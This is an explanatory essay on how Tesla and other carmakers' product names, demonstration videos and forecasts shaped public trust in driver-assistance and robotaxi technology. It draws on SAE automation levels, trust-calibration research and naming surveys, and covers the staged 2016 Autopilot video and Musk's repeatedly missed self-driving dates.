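# How company communication shaped public trust in self-driving technology, and what corrected it

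## Levels of driving automation, and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

Driving automation is technology that does some or all of the work of steering a car, controlling its speed and watching the road. The public has met it in two forms. Carmakers sell driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the person at the wheel watches the road and stays ready to act at all times. A few companies, most famously Waymo, run robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. Since 2015, both kinds of company have described their systems to the public through product names, demonstration videos, forecasts, sponsored media and safety statistics.

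Many owners of driver-assistance cars trusted them too much, while most of the public feared cars that do drive themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 percent of Cadillac Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, though neither system makes a car self-driving. In 2025, six in ten US drivers told the motoring association AAA that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to Valerie Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Few of them can have been speaking from experience, since *America meets the self-driving car*, by Irfan Batur and Ram Pendyala, estimated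 in early 2026 that about 7 percent of US adults had ever ridden in one.

The owners were clearly mistaken. Whether the people who feared driverless cars were also mistaken depends on how safe the cars are, which is harder to determine. To judge either group's trust, we need to know what the machine can do, and engineers have a scale for describing that.

### The six levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued its scale of driving automation in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021, under the title *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

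| Level | SAE's name | Who must watch the road | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver | An ordinary car, even one that brakes by itself in an emergency |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver | Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The driver | Cruise control and lane centering working together, as in Autopilot |
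| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, but the driver must take over when it signals | A "traffic jam chauffeur" for slow queues |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system | A driverless taxi that works only in certain areas |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system | A car that could drive anywhere in all conditions; nobody sells one |

The examples for the top three levels follow the Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*. The Level 0 entry may surprise people who think of emergency braking as automation. SAE leaves it out of the scale, along with electronic stability control (which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid), because these systems act only for a moment and don't change the driver's job. The US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), once had its own five-level scale, published by the U.S. Department of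 Transportation, that counted stability control as Level 1. The same level number can therefore have a different meaning in older documents.

A level of automation applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to the car itself. The same car can be at Level 2 on the highway with lane centering running and at Level 0 once the driver turns everything off. The level also reflects the role the designers gave the human, not what the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

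A system therefore does not move up a level just by getting better. Software that handles 99 miles out of 100 without help is still at Level 2 if its maker relies on a person to catch problems in the hundredth. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, describes the level as a promise from the developer to the public and offers a test that anyone can apply: if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving.

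The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is important, but from the driver's seat the two can feel identical for an hour at a time, since in both the car steers itself and slows for traffic. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride." A Level 4 passenger can sleep, and watching the road would do her little good anyway, because the car may have no pedals. If a Level 2 driver falls asleep, nobody is left to catch the system's mistakes, and the maker designed it on the assumption that the driver would catch them.

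Even the regulator has struggled with terminology. In late 2018 NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles for Safety* listed "Highway autopilot" among future fully automated features and stated that fully autonomous cars "will become a reality". The agency now writes that such systems may one day handle the whole driving task, and it avoids the term "self-driving" because people too often wrongly associate it with how they should use the cars they own today. The same page uses "highway pilot" as its example of a Level 2 technology.

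### Trust, reliance and the diagonal line

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. It defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they do. A poll that asks people whether they would feel safe measures trust, while a crash investigator who finds that nobody had a hand on the wheel has measured reliance. The IIHS survey includes some evidence of both. Around 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point shut off and refused to restart, which these two systems do after a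 driver ignores repeated warnings. IIHS cautions that some people confused this lockout with an ordinary pause.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Their chart plots capability along the bottom and trust up the side, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. A person on the line has calibrated trust. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short.

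A crew can come to trust a machine too much without any change of mind, as happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The officers had reason to trust the ship's automated navigation while it worked. When it malfunctioned, its capability dropped to almost nothing but their trust stayed the same, which moved them left on the chart, above the line where trust matches capability. Nobody intervened, and according to Lee and See, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

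Their example from below the line comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The controllers were well to the right on the chart, but the operators' trust in them was near the bottom. This caused no accident to investigate, but the mills lost some of the equipment's benefit. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) describes the equivalent on the road, a driver who keeps hold of the wheel although the automation would drive more safely overall.

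Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide terms for the behaviour that results from trusting automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they trace most often to false alarms, because operators learn to ignore a warning that is often wrong. They also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. A critic could argue that Level 2 is itself abuse, because it takes over the steering and braking that keep a driver alert and leaves the driver to monitor the system, which people do badly when nothing happens. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long IIHS study of Volvo's Level 2 system. One of the three groups of drivers was distracted more than 30 percent of the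 time while using it, and the researchers linked the technology to more distraction in all three.

Showing trust as one point on a chart is also a simplification, as Lee and See recognise. A person's trust may have poor resolution, so that large differences in capability hardly change it. It may also lack specificity, so that a driver trusts "the car" when she ought to trust lane centering on a well-marked highway and distrust it where the lane markings have worn away. Specificity matters a good deal with Level 2 systems because their capability changes from one minute to the next. For *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked what its assistance features were doing. Most of those without training struggled to tell when lane centering was inactive. A short orientation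 helped many people notice, but often they still could not explain why it had happened.

Trusting partial automation too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little, but the reverse may be true of robotaxis. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions, and the institute's president compared it to power windows or heated seats. An owner who never switches it on therefore gives up some comfort, while one who trusts it too much can die. A robotaxi passenger isn't asked to watch the road, so she can't misuse the car by looking away. If robotaxis do crash less than human drivers, refusing to ride in them leads to more injuries.

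### Autonowashing

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new owner has no record of performance, and few owners can inspect the process. Lee and See note that people in this position rely on similar past experiences, reputation and gossip. Much of the second-hand information about a car starts with the company selling it.

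Liza Dixon, an American researcher in Germany who studies how people and machines interact, named the resulting problem in *Autonowashing* (2020). She modelled the word on greenwashing, the practice of advertising an environmental record that a company does not have. Sam Abuelsamid (2020), in *Regulators Are Finally Starting to Tackle Autonowashing*, quotes her definition of autonowashing as making unverified or misleading claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision" that a partly autonomous product needs. The term covers only misleading people about supervision, so boasting about how smoothly a car changes lanes does not count, but letting buyers think they may look away does, even if every word in the brochure is defensible.

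She argues that descriptions in marketing and the press shape what people think a system can do, and that these perceptions later shape how they use it. When a description overstates what the system can do, drivers wrongly believe they understand the car, trust it more than its capability warrants, and take their hands off the wheel and their attention off the road. She told TNW in *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020) that the SAE levels do not solve this, because they were not made for consumers to understand at a glance. Tesla is the usual example of such overstatement, but other companies have done it too. Abuelsamid points out that Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, regularly used "autonomous" for a system that the company's own American marketers called ProPILOT Assist.

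The survey of owners fits the argument that company claims cause overtrust, since only 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. But the survey cannot establish causation. Super Cruise users had the highest figure, and that system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, so its design may have influenced them as much as its commercials did. The owners also differed in age and sex, and they had chosen their cars. Experiments that give people only a system's name come closer to isolating the effect of the words.

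Dixon also claims, according to Gizmodo, that people who learn to doubt cars sold as fully autonomous today are likely to keep doubting when truly autonomous cars arrive. If she is right, the same advertising could lead owners to overtrust the cars and everyone else to distrust them. This is plausible but harder to test than the first claim, because frightening news about crashes reached the public over the same years.

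### Who can act

Three public bodies have done the most to correct these beliefs in the United States. NHTSA can set binding safety standards, investigate defects and press for recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale, because manufacturers certify their own. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. When it sent recommendations to carmakers after a string of Autopilot deaths, five replied promptly and Tesla, according to TNW, ignored the board. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers, dealers and driverless testing, so it can withdraw a company's permission to sell or test in the state, but it cannot write federal safety standards or order a recall.

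### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- October 2015: Tesla releases Autopilot to its owners.
- May 2016: Joshua Brown dies in Florida when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot engaged, hits a truck.
- March 2018: An Uber test vehicle kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Nine weeks later, according to Insurance Journal (2019), AAA publishes a survey in which 73 percent of Americans express anxiety about self-driving cars.
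- March 2019: A Tesla Model 3 goes under a tractor-trailer in Florida and its driver dies. The NTSB's preliminary investigation finds that Autopilot was on.
- May 2020: Dixon publishes her paper on autonowashing.
- July 2020: A German court rules against Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.
- October 2023: A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the California DMV suspends the company's driverless permits.
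- 2025: The US Department of Transportation announces a new framework for automated vehicles, and NHTSA amends its order on crash reporting.
- December 2025: The California DMV finds that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot in its marketing broke state law.
- February and March 2026: Batur and Pendyala's survey finds that 81 percent of US adults know that driverless ride services exist.

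## What the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving led drivers to expect

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both driver-assistance systems, Autopilot for highways and FSD for city streets as well, but neither name indicates that the driver has to supervise. According to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026), the company now adds "(Supervised)" to the FSD name in the United States and calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China. But Tesla sold cars under the older names for years, and since 2017 researchers have measured what people took those names to mean.

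### How buyers read a name

A product name is among the first things a buyer learns about a feature, and she can infer from it what is safe to do. If she hears "self-driving", she concludes that the car will do the driving, and may decide on her own that she can answer a text message.

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, use the term "mental model" for a driver's beliefs about what the car will do in a given situation. Drivers first form this model from advertising, news, friends and dealers, then revise it as they drive. Singer and Jenness cite blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate descriptions of safety-critical systems. Greg Brannon of AAA, who leads an effort to standardise the names of driver-assistance features, told Fortune (2020)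 that an overstated name primes a driver to expect more than the system can do.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" is correct only for a system whose user need not pay attention (Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*). By that standard, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is the wrong name for a Level 2 system. Tesla's other name, "Autopilot", is harder to judge because it comes from aviation, where a crew stays on duty while the autopilot flies.

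Level 2 is also hard to name, since the car steers and brakes while the human monitors. Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, asked an online sample of drivers to rate 13 terms from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), with separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. An ideal Level 2 name would score high on steering and speed and low on monitoring. In several cases the ratings did not match the technical definitions, and Singer and Jenness report that consumers associated "Autopilot" with more automation than the brand names of other Level 2 systems. An earlier online survey by Abraham, Reimer and colleagues (2017), *What's in a Name*, found that names can change how people expect to divide responsibility with the car.

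### Five names without their brands

In a 2018 telephone survey, IIHS asked about behaviour more directly. It interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers about five names then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Each driver heard two of the names, picked at random, without the car brand or a description of the system, and judged whether various behaviours would be safe while using each system. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the answers can be attributed to the names and what people already associated with them.

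IIHS reported that 48 percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, against 33 percent or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, against 3 percent for the others. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) adds that Autopilot ranked highest for every behaviour in the survey, while the other names differed less from one another. About 800 people judged each name, so a 15-point gap is far too large to be chance. Only about 50 people thought they could nap with Autopilot, but it is alarming that anyone took the name so literally.

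The answers also had little to do with what the systems allow. People judged hands-free driving safest with Autopilot, although Tesla's manual described its steering as a hands-on feature. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Although the question left out the brand, some respondents must have thought of Tesla when they heard "Autopilot", which was far more famous than Driving Assistant Plus. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, found in an online survey that drivers who trust a car brand more also place more initial trust in fully automated driving. So part of the 15 points may be due to Tesla's reputation. This doesn't matter to a buyer, who meets the name and the reputation together, but it matters somewhat to a regulator deciding whether to ban a word, because the reputation would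 survive the ban.

AAA polls show how common it is to overestimate driver-support systems, but they can't tie the mistake to any one name. In January 2023, 22 percent of Americans expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT, or Pilot Assist" to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Nearly one in ten drivers believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep. AAA grouped the names in one question and had no plainer name for comparison. AAA's *What's in a Name*, an undated page, reports that four in ten Americans misjudge such systems because of their names. A person can misjudge a system without expecting it to drive unsupervised, so the two figures don't show whether public understanding improved or worsened.

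### What the word "(Supervised)" changes

The newest figures come from a survey that Britain's Department for Transport commissioned as it considered which terms to reserve for cars that actually drive themselves. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports answers from 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, whom the polling company Ipsos surveyed online in March 2025. One question asked how much attention a driver needs to pay when each of several features is on. For all five features below, the correct answer was full attention.

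| Name | No attention needed | Some attention, ready to take over | Full attention (correct) | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| Super Cruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise (Ford) | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Whether asked about Autopilot or Super Cruise, about a third of people got the answer right. The rest were more likely to give a wrong answer about Autopilot and more likely to say they didn't know about Super Cruise. This seems to me the most useful finding in the survey, because people who know they don't know have a reason to read the manual that confidently wrong people lack.

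Adding "(Supervised)" left the total share of wrong answers at 44 percent, and Moss and colleagues conclude that the word does not necessarily make things clearer. I think this understates its effect. The share who thought the driver need pay no attention at all fell from 12 percent to 4. Most of these people seem to have moved to "some attention", which is still wrong for a Level 2 system but much less dangerous. Answers about specific activities improved too. The share who thought drivers may take their hands off the wheel fell from 32 percent to 22, and the share who thought they may use a hand-held phone fell from 18 percent to 12. However, the same people judged both versions, and seeing the pair may have drawn their attention to the extra word, whereas a buyer sees only one version.

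The professional consensus that Smith describes on the meaning of "self-driving" has evidently not reached the public. In the survey, only 11 percent said that "a self-driving car" in general needs no attention, almost the same share as for Full Self-Driving, and 31 percent said that it needs full attention. This is possibly because people have learned the term from the cars on sale. Those who believed that a self-driving car was already available in Britain mostly named Tesla.

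### One car under two descriptions

Unlike surveys that ask people about cars they aren't driving, a study by Singer and Jenness, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, had people drive one. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., none of whom had driven a Level 2 car, and taught them to use Cadillac's Super Cruise under one of two invented names. Half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that contained the same safety facts but stressed what the system could do and how much effort it saved. The AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly in a flat tone. The researchers covered the Cadillac logos to keep the brand's reputation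 from influencing the drivers.

After training, 88 of the 90 participants understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times, but the AutonoDrive group still expected much more of the car than the other group did. Its members were more confident that the system would act on its own to avoid a crash in all eight collision scenarios on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane, even though the researchers had told both groups that it responded only to vehicles ahead. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using it.

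The participants then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway. In the first stretch analysed, the AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 81 percent of the time and the DriveAssist drivers 61 percent. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so the figure measures confidence, not misuse. Slow reactions would be more worrying. Near the end of the eastbound leg, the car handed back control without advance notice, and the number of drivers who took longer than four seconds to take the wheel did not differ significantly between the groups.

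In its short summary of the experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) instead highlights that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer to take control. In the full report, the figures are 23 percent for AutonoDrive drivers and 6 percent for the other group, a difference of roughly six drivers. The researchers in the passenger seat also often told slow drivers to take control, which makes the times harder to interpret. I wouldn't rely much on this result.

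Driving the car did little to correct these beliefs and sometimes made them worse. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought that the system would slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62 percent thought so. The freeway was quiet and the weather dry, so most people never saw the system reach a limit. After the drive, 84 percent of the DriveAssist group knew that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside, but only 44 percent of the AutonoDrive group did. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group as a whole still overestimated it, so noticing the exaggeration may not have helped.

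Experience can correct drivers' mental model of a system when they encounter its limits. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out possible problems, or one that added problems that did not exist. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, everyone's beliefs became more accurate. The people whose description had left out problems ended with the lowest trust. This is small-scale support for Liza Dixon's claim that people who learn to doubt an oversold system keep doubting it, though the experiment covered one feature over six weeks and not the public's view of driverless cars.

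Singer and Jenness say they can't tell how much of the AutonoDrive effect comes from the name, because they changed the name, pictures, tone and emphasis together. The peer-reviewed version of the experiment, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), draws its conclusion about training that emphasizes capabilities and downplays limitations. In practice, companies also change all of these together, so the experiment is still a fair test of marketing in general.

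### Tesla's defence of the name

Soon after IIHS released its telephone survey, Tesla responded in an email that Digital Trends published in *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*. Tesla wrote that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that if IIHS opposed the name Autopilot, "presumably they are equally opposed to the name automobile." The company also said that it gives owners clear guidance, with instructions in the car before and during use, and that drivers can't use Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the car detects that they are not engaged.

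This defence has some merit. Teoh acknowledges that only a limited share of his respondents had experience with advanced driver assistance. People who know only a system's name have to guess what it does, so the survey mostly measured guesses. The joke about the automobile also has a point. The word means "self-moving", but it misleads nobody because everyone knows what cars do. If owners learn what Autopilot does in the same way, the literal meaning of its name won't mislead them either.

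Defenders of the name also point to aviation. An aircraft's autopilot can hold a course and an altitude, but the pilots still monitor it and take over when needed. To anyone who knows this, "Autopilot" is a fairly accurate name for Level 2, since the machine handles the controls and a human supervises.

The aviation argument depends on car buyers knowing this. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, doubted that they do. In a comment on the board's 2017 report on a fatal crash, which Singer and Jenness quote, he worried that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task." NHTSA criticised the name on similar grounds in 2024. The British survey allows a rough check on whether the association with aircraft misleads people, because it also asked about the name "Co-pilot". With Co-pilot, 22 percent thought a driver may take their hands off the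 wheel, against 35 percent with Autopilot. The association with aircraft therefore can't be the whole problem. People seem to understand that a co-pilot assists somebody who is still flying.

The analogy is also weak for people who understand aircraft, because pilots train to monitor automation and, at cruising altitude, usually have longer to respond than a driver closing on a stopped truck. Even professional training does not always prevent overtrust, as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed.

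In a 2022 IIHS survey, 42 percent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Tesla was right that the opinions of people who don't own its cars are poor evidence of what owners believe, but many owners had not learned what the company said it taught them about the system's limits. Many users also reported being locked out of Autopilot, which suggests that this safeguard works as Tesla described.

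Interviews with owners help explain why the effect of instruction fades. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of the two systems for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Drivers grew complacent with Autopilot over time, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to drive hands-free, let their minds wander, or slept. FSD Beta, an early version with the bolder name, required constant supervision because it was unfinished. Drivers seem to have relaxed more with Autopilot, which gave them less trouble, so the name was probably not the main influence on them.

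FSD has since improved, and some of its users now report similar lapses. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), based on interviews with FSD operators, describes confidence that grew gradually with use. One participant had used it in a storm with almost no visibility through the windshield. Another thought the system drove "much better than me". Some also noticed their attention slipping, and one felt nervous when returning to manual driving. Owners do learn from experience, as Tesla assumes, but after many uneventful drives they mostly come to believe that they do not need to watch.

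Experience did not help in the British survey either. Among people who had driven with at least one driver-assistance feature, 50 percent were wrong about the attention that Autopilot needs, compared with 34 percent of those who had not. I would treat this comparison with some care because the features ranged from parking assistance to lane-departure warnings, so few of these people may have used Autopilot itself. Respondents who click "yes" to everything in an online survey would also be counted as both experienced and mistaken.

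### Beliefs, behaviour and crashes

There is strong evidence that names affect what people say in surveys. The telephone survey assigned names at random, and the British survey found similar differences seven years later in another country. The evidence that names affect what drivers do at the wheel is much weaker, because the AutonoDrive experiment changed more than the name and the drivers were using a hands-free system. There is no direct evidence on whether names affect how often drivers crash.

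Owners' trust in these systems did not follow the telephone survey's ranking of the names. Digital Trends reports that ProPILOT Assist came second to Autopilot in that survey, with 33 percent thinking hands-free driving was safe. In the survey of owners, who had used the systems, ProPILOT Assist users were by far the most cautious and Super Cruise users the least. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but by the time people own a car, other influences are probably stronger than its name.

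Steering design may also explain why drivers treated Autopilot as self-driving. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that Ford and Nissan systems used "cooperative steering" at the time of their study, which keeps lane centering on while the driver steers within the lane. Tesla and General Motors systems did not. A Nissan driver can correct the car's position without switching anything off, which gives her a reason to keep her hands on the wheel. In a Tesla, the same correction would turn off Autopilot's lane centering. In the owner survey, users of the two systems without cooperative steering were the most inclined to treat them as self-driving, so those data can't be used to separate the effect of the name from that of the design.

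The effect of a system's name is also hard to separate from the effect of its advertising. IIHS noted that commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and suggested that both marketing and design had contributed to the differences between owners.

Some of the gap between owners may reflect who buys which car. Most Autopilot and Super Cruise owners in the survey were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about evenly split. A quarter of the Autopilot owners were under 35. In the British survey, men and younger people were more often wrong about Autopilot, with 47 percent of men mistaken about the attention it needs, compared with 36 percent of women. Age can't explain the Super Cruise result, though, because most of its owners were over 50, and older people in the British survey were more likely to say they didn't know than to be confidently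 wrong.

Price could matter too, because someone who has paid extra for a feature has a reason to expect a lot from it and perhaps to use it more. None of these studies held price constant, so they don't show how much of drivers' confidence came from having paid extra.

The nearest thing to evidence on crashes comes from a German driving-simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), as described by Singer and Jenness. Participants received introductory material designed to either raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system. The high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, and when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash. The researchers changed a whole introduction rather than a name, and the crashes were simulated, but the experiment shows that what people read beforehand can affect what they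 do in an emergency.

In 2019, IIHS cited fatal Tesla crashes in 2016, 2018 and 2019 as signs that some owners were misusing Autopilot. Such crashes can show that a driver relied too much on the system, but not whether he would have watched the road if the system had a different name. To measure the name's effect, researchers would need crash rates for the same system under two names, with similar drivers on similar roads. Comparing crash rates before and after Tesla added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name would not isolate that effect, because Tesla also kept changing the software and made FSD subscription-only, which may have changed who uses it.

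## Demonstration videos, forecasts and the small print

In 2016 Tesla showed a car driving itself in its publicity, but told drivers in the owner's manual to hold the wheel and stay fully attentive. A buyer had probably seen the publicity but may never have opened the manual.

### The October 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption reads "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and adds that he is not doing anything and the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter as a drive with "no human input at all" through city streets and along a highway, after which the car found a parking spot.

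The public learned only slowly how Tesla had made the video. In 2021 the *New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that engineers had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed this only because of a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. The lawyer for Huang's widow questioned Elluswamy under oath in July 2022, and Claims Journal (2023) carried Reuters' report of the transcript.

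Elluswamy testified that his team filmed the demonstration at Musk's request. The car followed a predetermined route using 3D maps. During test runs, drivers intervened and took control. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody inside, it hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. Asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in the cars then on sale, he answered, "It does not," and said the intent was "to portray what was possible to build into the system."

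His testimony doesn't prove that the caption was false about the drive in the finished film, since the interventions he described happened in test runs. But one successful drive shows only that a system can complete a route. A driver deciding whether to look away needs to know how often it fails, and the film left out the failed attempts. It also didn't disclose that no customer's car could do what the Model X was doing.

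A demonstration in June 2025 had a milder version of the same problem. According to Musk, a Model Y drove about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's home with nobody in it. The drive was real, but on delivery Tesla switched the car back to the supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the buyer had to monitor.

### "Full self-driving hardware"

On October 19, 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that all the cars it was producing had full self-driving hardware. Highways Magazine's *All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware* (2016) lists eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a radar, and quotes the company's claim that they allowed a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". According to The Drive, Musk told reporters that the hardware was fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy", the top of the SAE scale. The same article notes that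 new cars would at first have limited emergency braking, lane holding and cruise control while Tesla calibrated them. Buyers of the new cars therefore temporarily had less working driver assistance than owners of older Teslas.

Tesla's announcement said that the cars had the equipment to drive themselves once the software was ready, not that they could already do so. Tesla presented this as a specification, but it was a forecast, because nobody could know whether the equipment was sufficient until somebody had written software that drove safely with it, and Tesla had not.

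Musk made the claim again in April 2019, when Tesla replaced its Nvidia chips with its own. Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019) quotes him as saying that cars in production had "everything necessary for full self driving" and that only the software had to improve. He withdrew the claim on an April 2026 earnings call. According to Quartz (2026), he said that Hardware 3, the computer with those chips, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" because its memory bandwidth is too low.

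Quartz estimates that about 4 million cars need new computers and cameras. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) estimates 3.5 million, or 40 percent of all Teslas on the road, and reports that many owners have sued after paying thousands of dollars upfront for the feature. Tesla offered them a discount on a newer car or a replacement of the computer and cameras. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place before the October 2026 call, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

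### The record of forecasts

Musk has also repeatedly given dates by which Teslas would drive without supervision.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy in about three years | In late 2018 Tesla was still selling only driver assistance |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
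| February 2019 | Cars that complete whole trips without intervention by the end of 2019 | Cars still needed a driver |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none; in October 2020 a few owners received a test version of FSD that needed supervision |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5, "I think later this year" | FSD remained at Level 2 |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began on June 22 for invited passengers, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
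| July 2025 | Owners can add their own cars to the robotaxi network in 2026 | By September 2026 no private owner had earned money this way |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | In October, Tesla moved the date to about the second quarter of 2027 |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised service in "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026, which Musk described as a hope | Two states as of December 3 |

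The forecasts up to 2023 missed by years. In 2025 Musk made a much narrower forecast of an unsupervised service in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). Tesla started the service on time, but with a person in the car to monitor it, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. Commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, began in Austin on September 3 (NHTSA, 2026). The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets safety standards.

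Tesla's robotaxis covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by the shareholder meeting on December 3, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Musk also said Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month. Since a Cybercab has no controls, its owner could not supervise it in the usual way. These sales could arguably fulfil the forecast that customers' cars would drive unsupervised by the fourth quarter, but only for a handful of people.

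Owners of other Teslas are still waiting. *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own* (Mathews, 2025) reported a forecast from a July 2025 earnings call that they could rent their cars out as robotaxis. Essentially the same forecast dates back to 2019. The newest date, "somewhere around Q2 next year", came from Elluswamy, the engineer who had testified about the video and is now Tesla's head of AI.

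When Musk guessed in April 2026 that unsupervised FSD would arrive in the fourth quarter, he also said that deploying it widely made no sense while Tesla was preparing considerably safer software. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) calls this a moving goalpost, because a better version will always be on the way. But waiting for safer software is reasonable, and Tesla would have had less to explain if it hadn't promised the feature for earlier dates.

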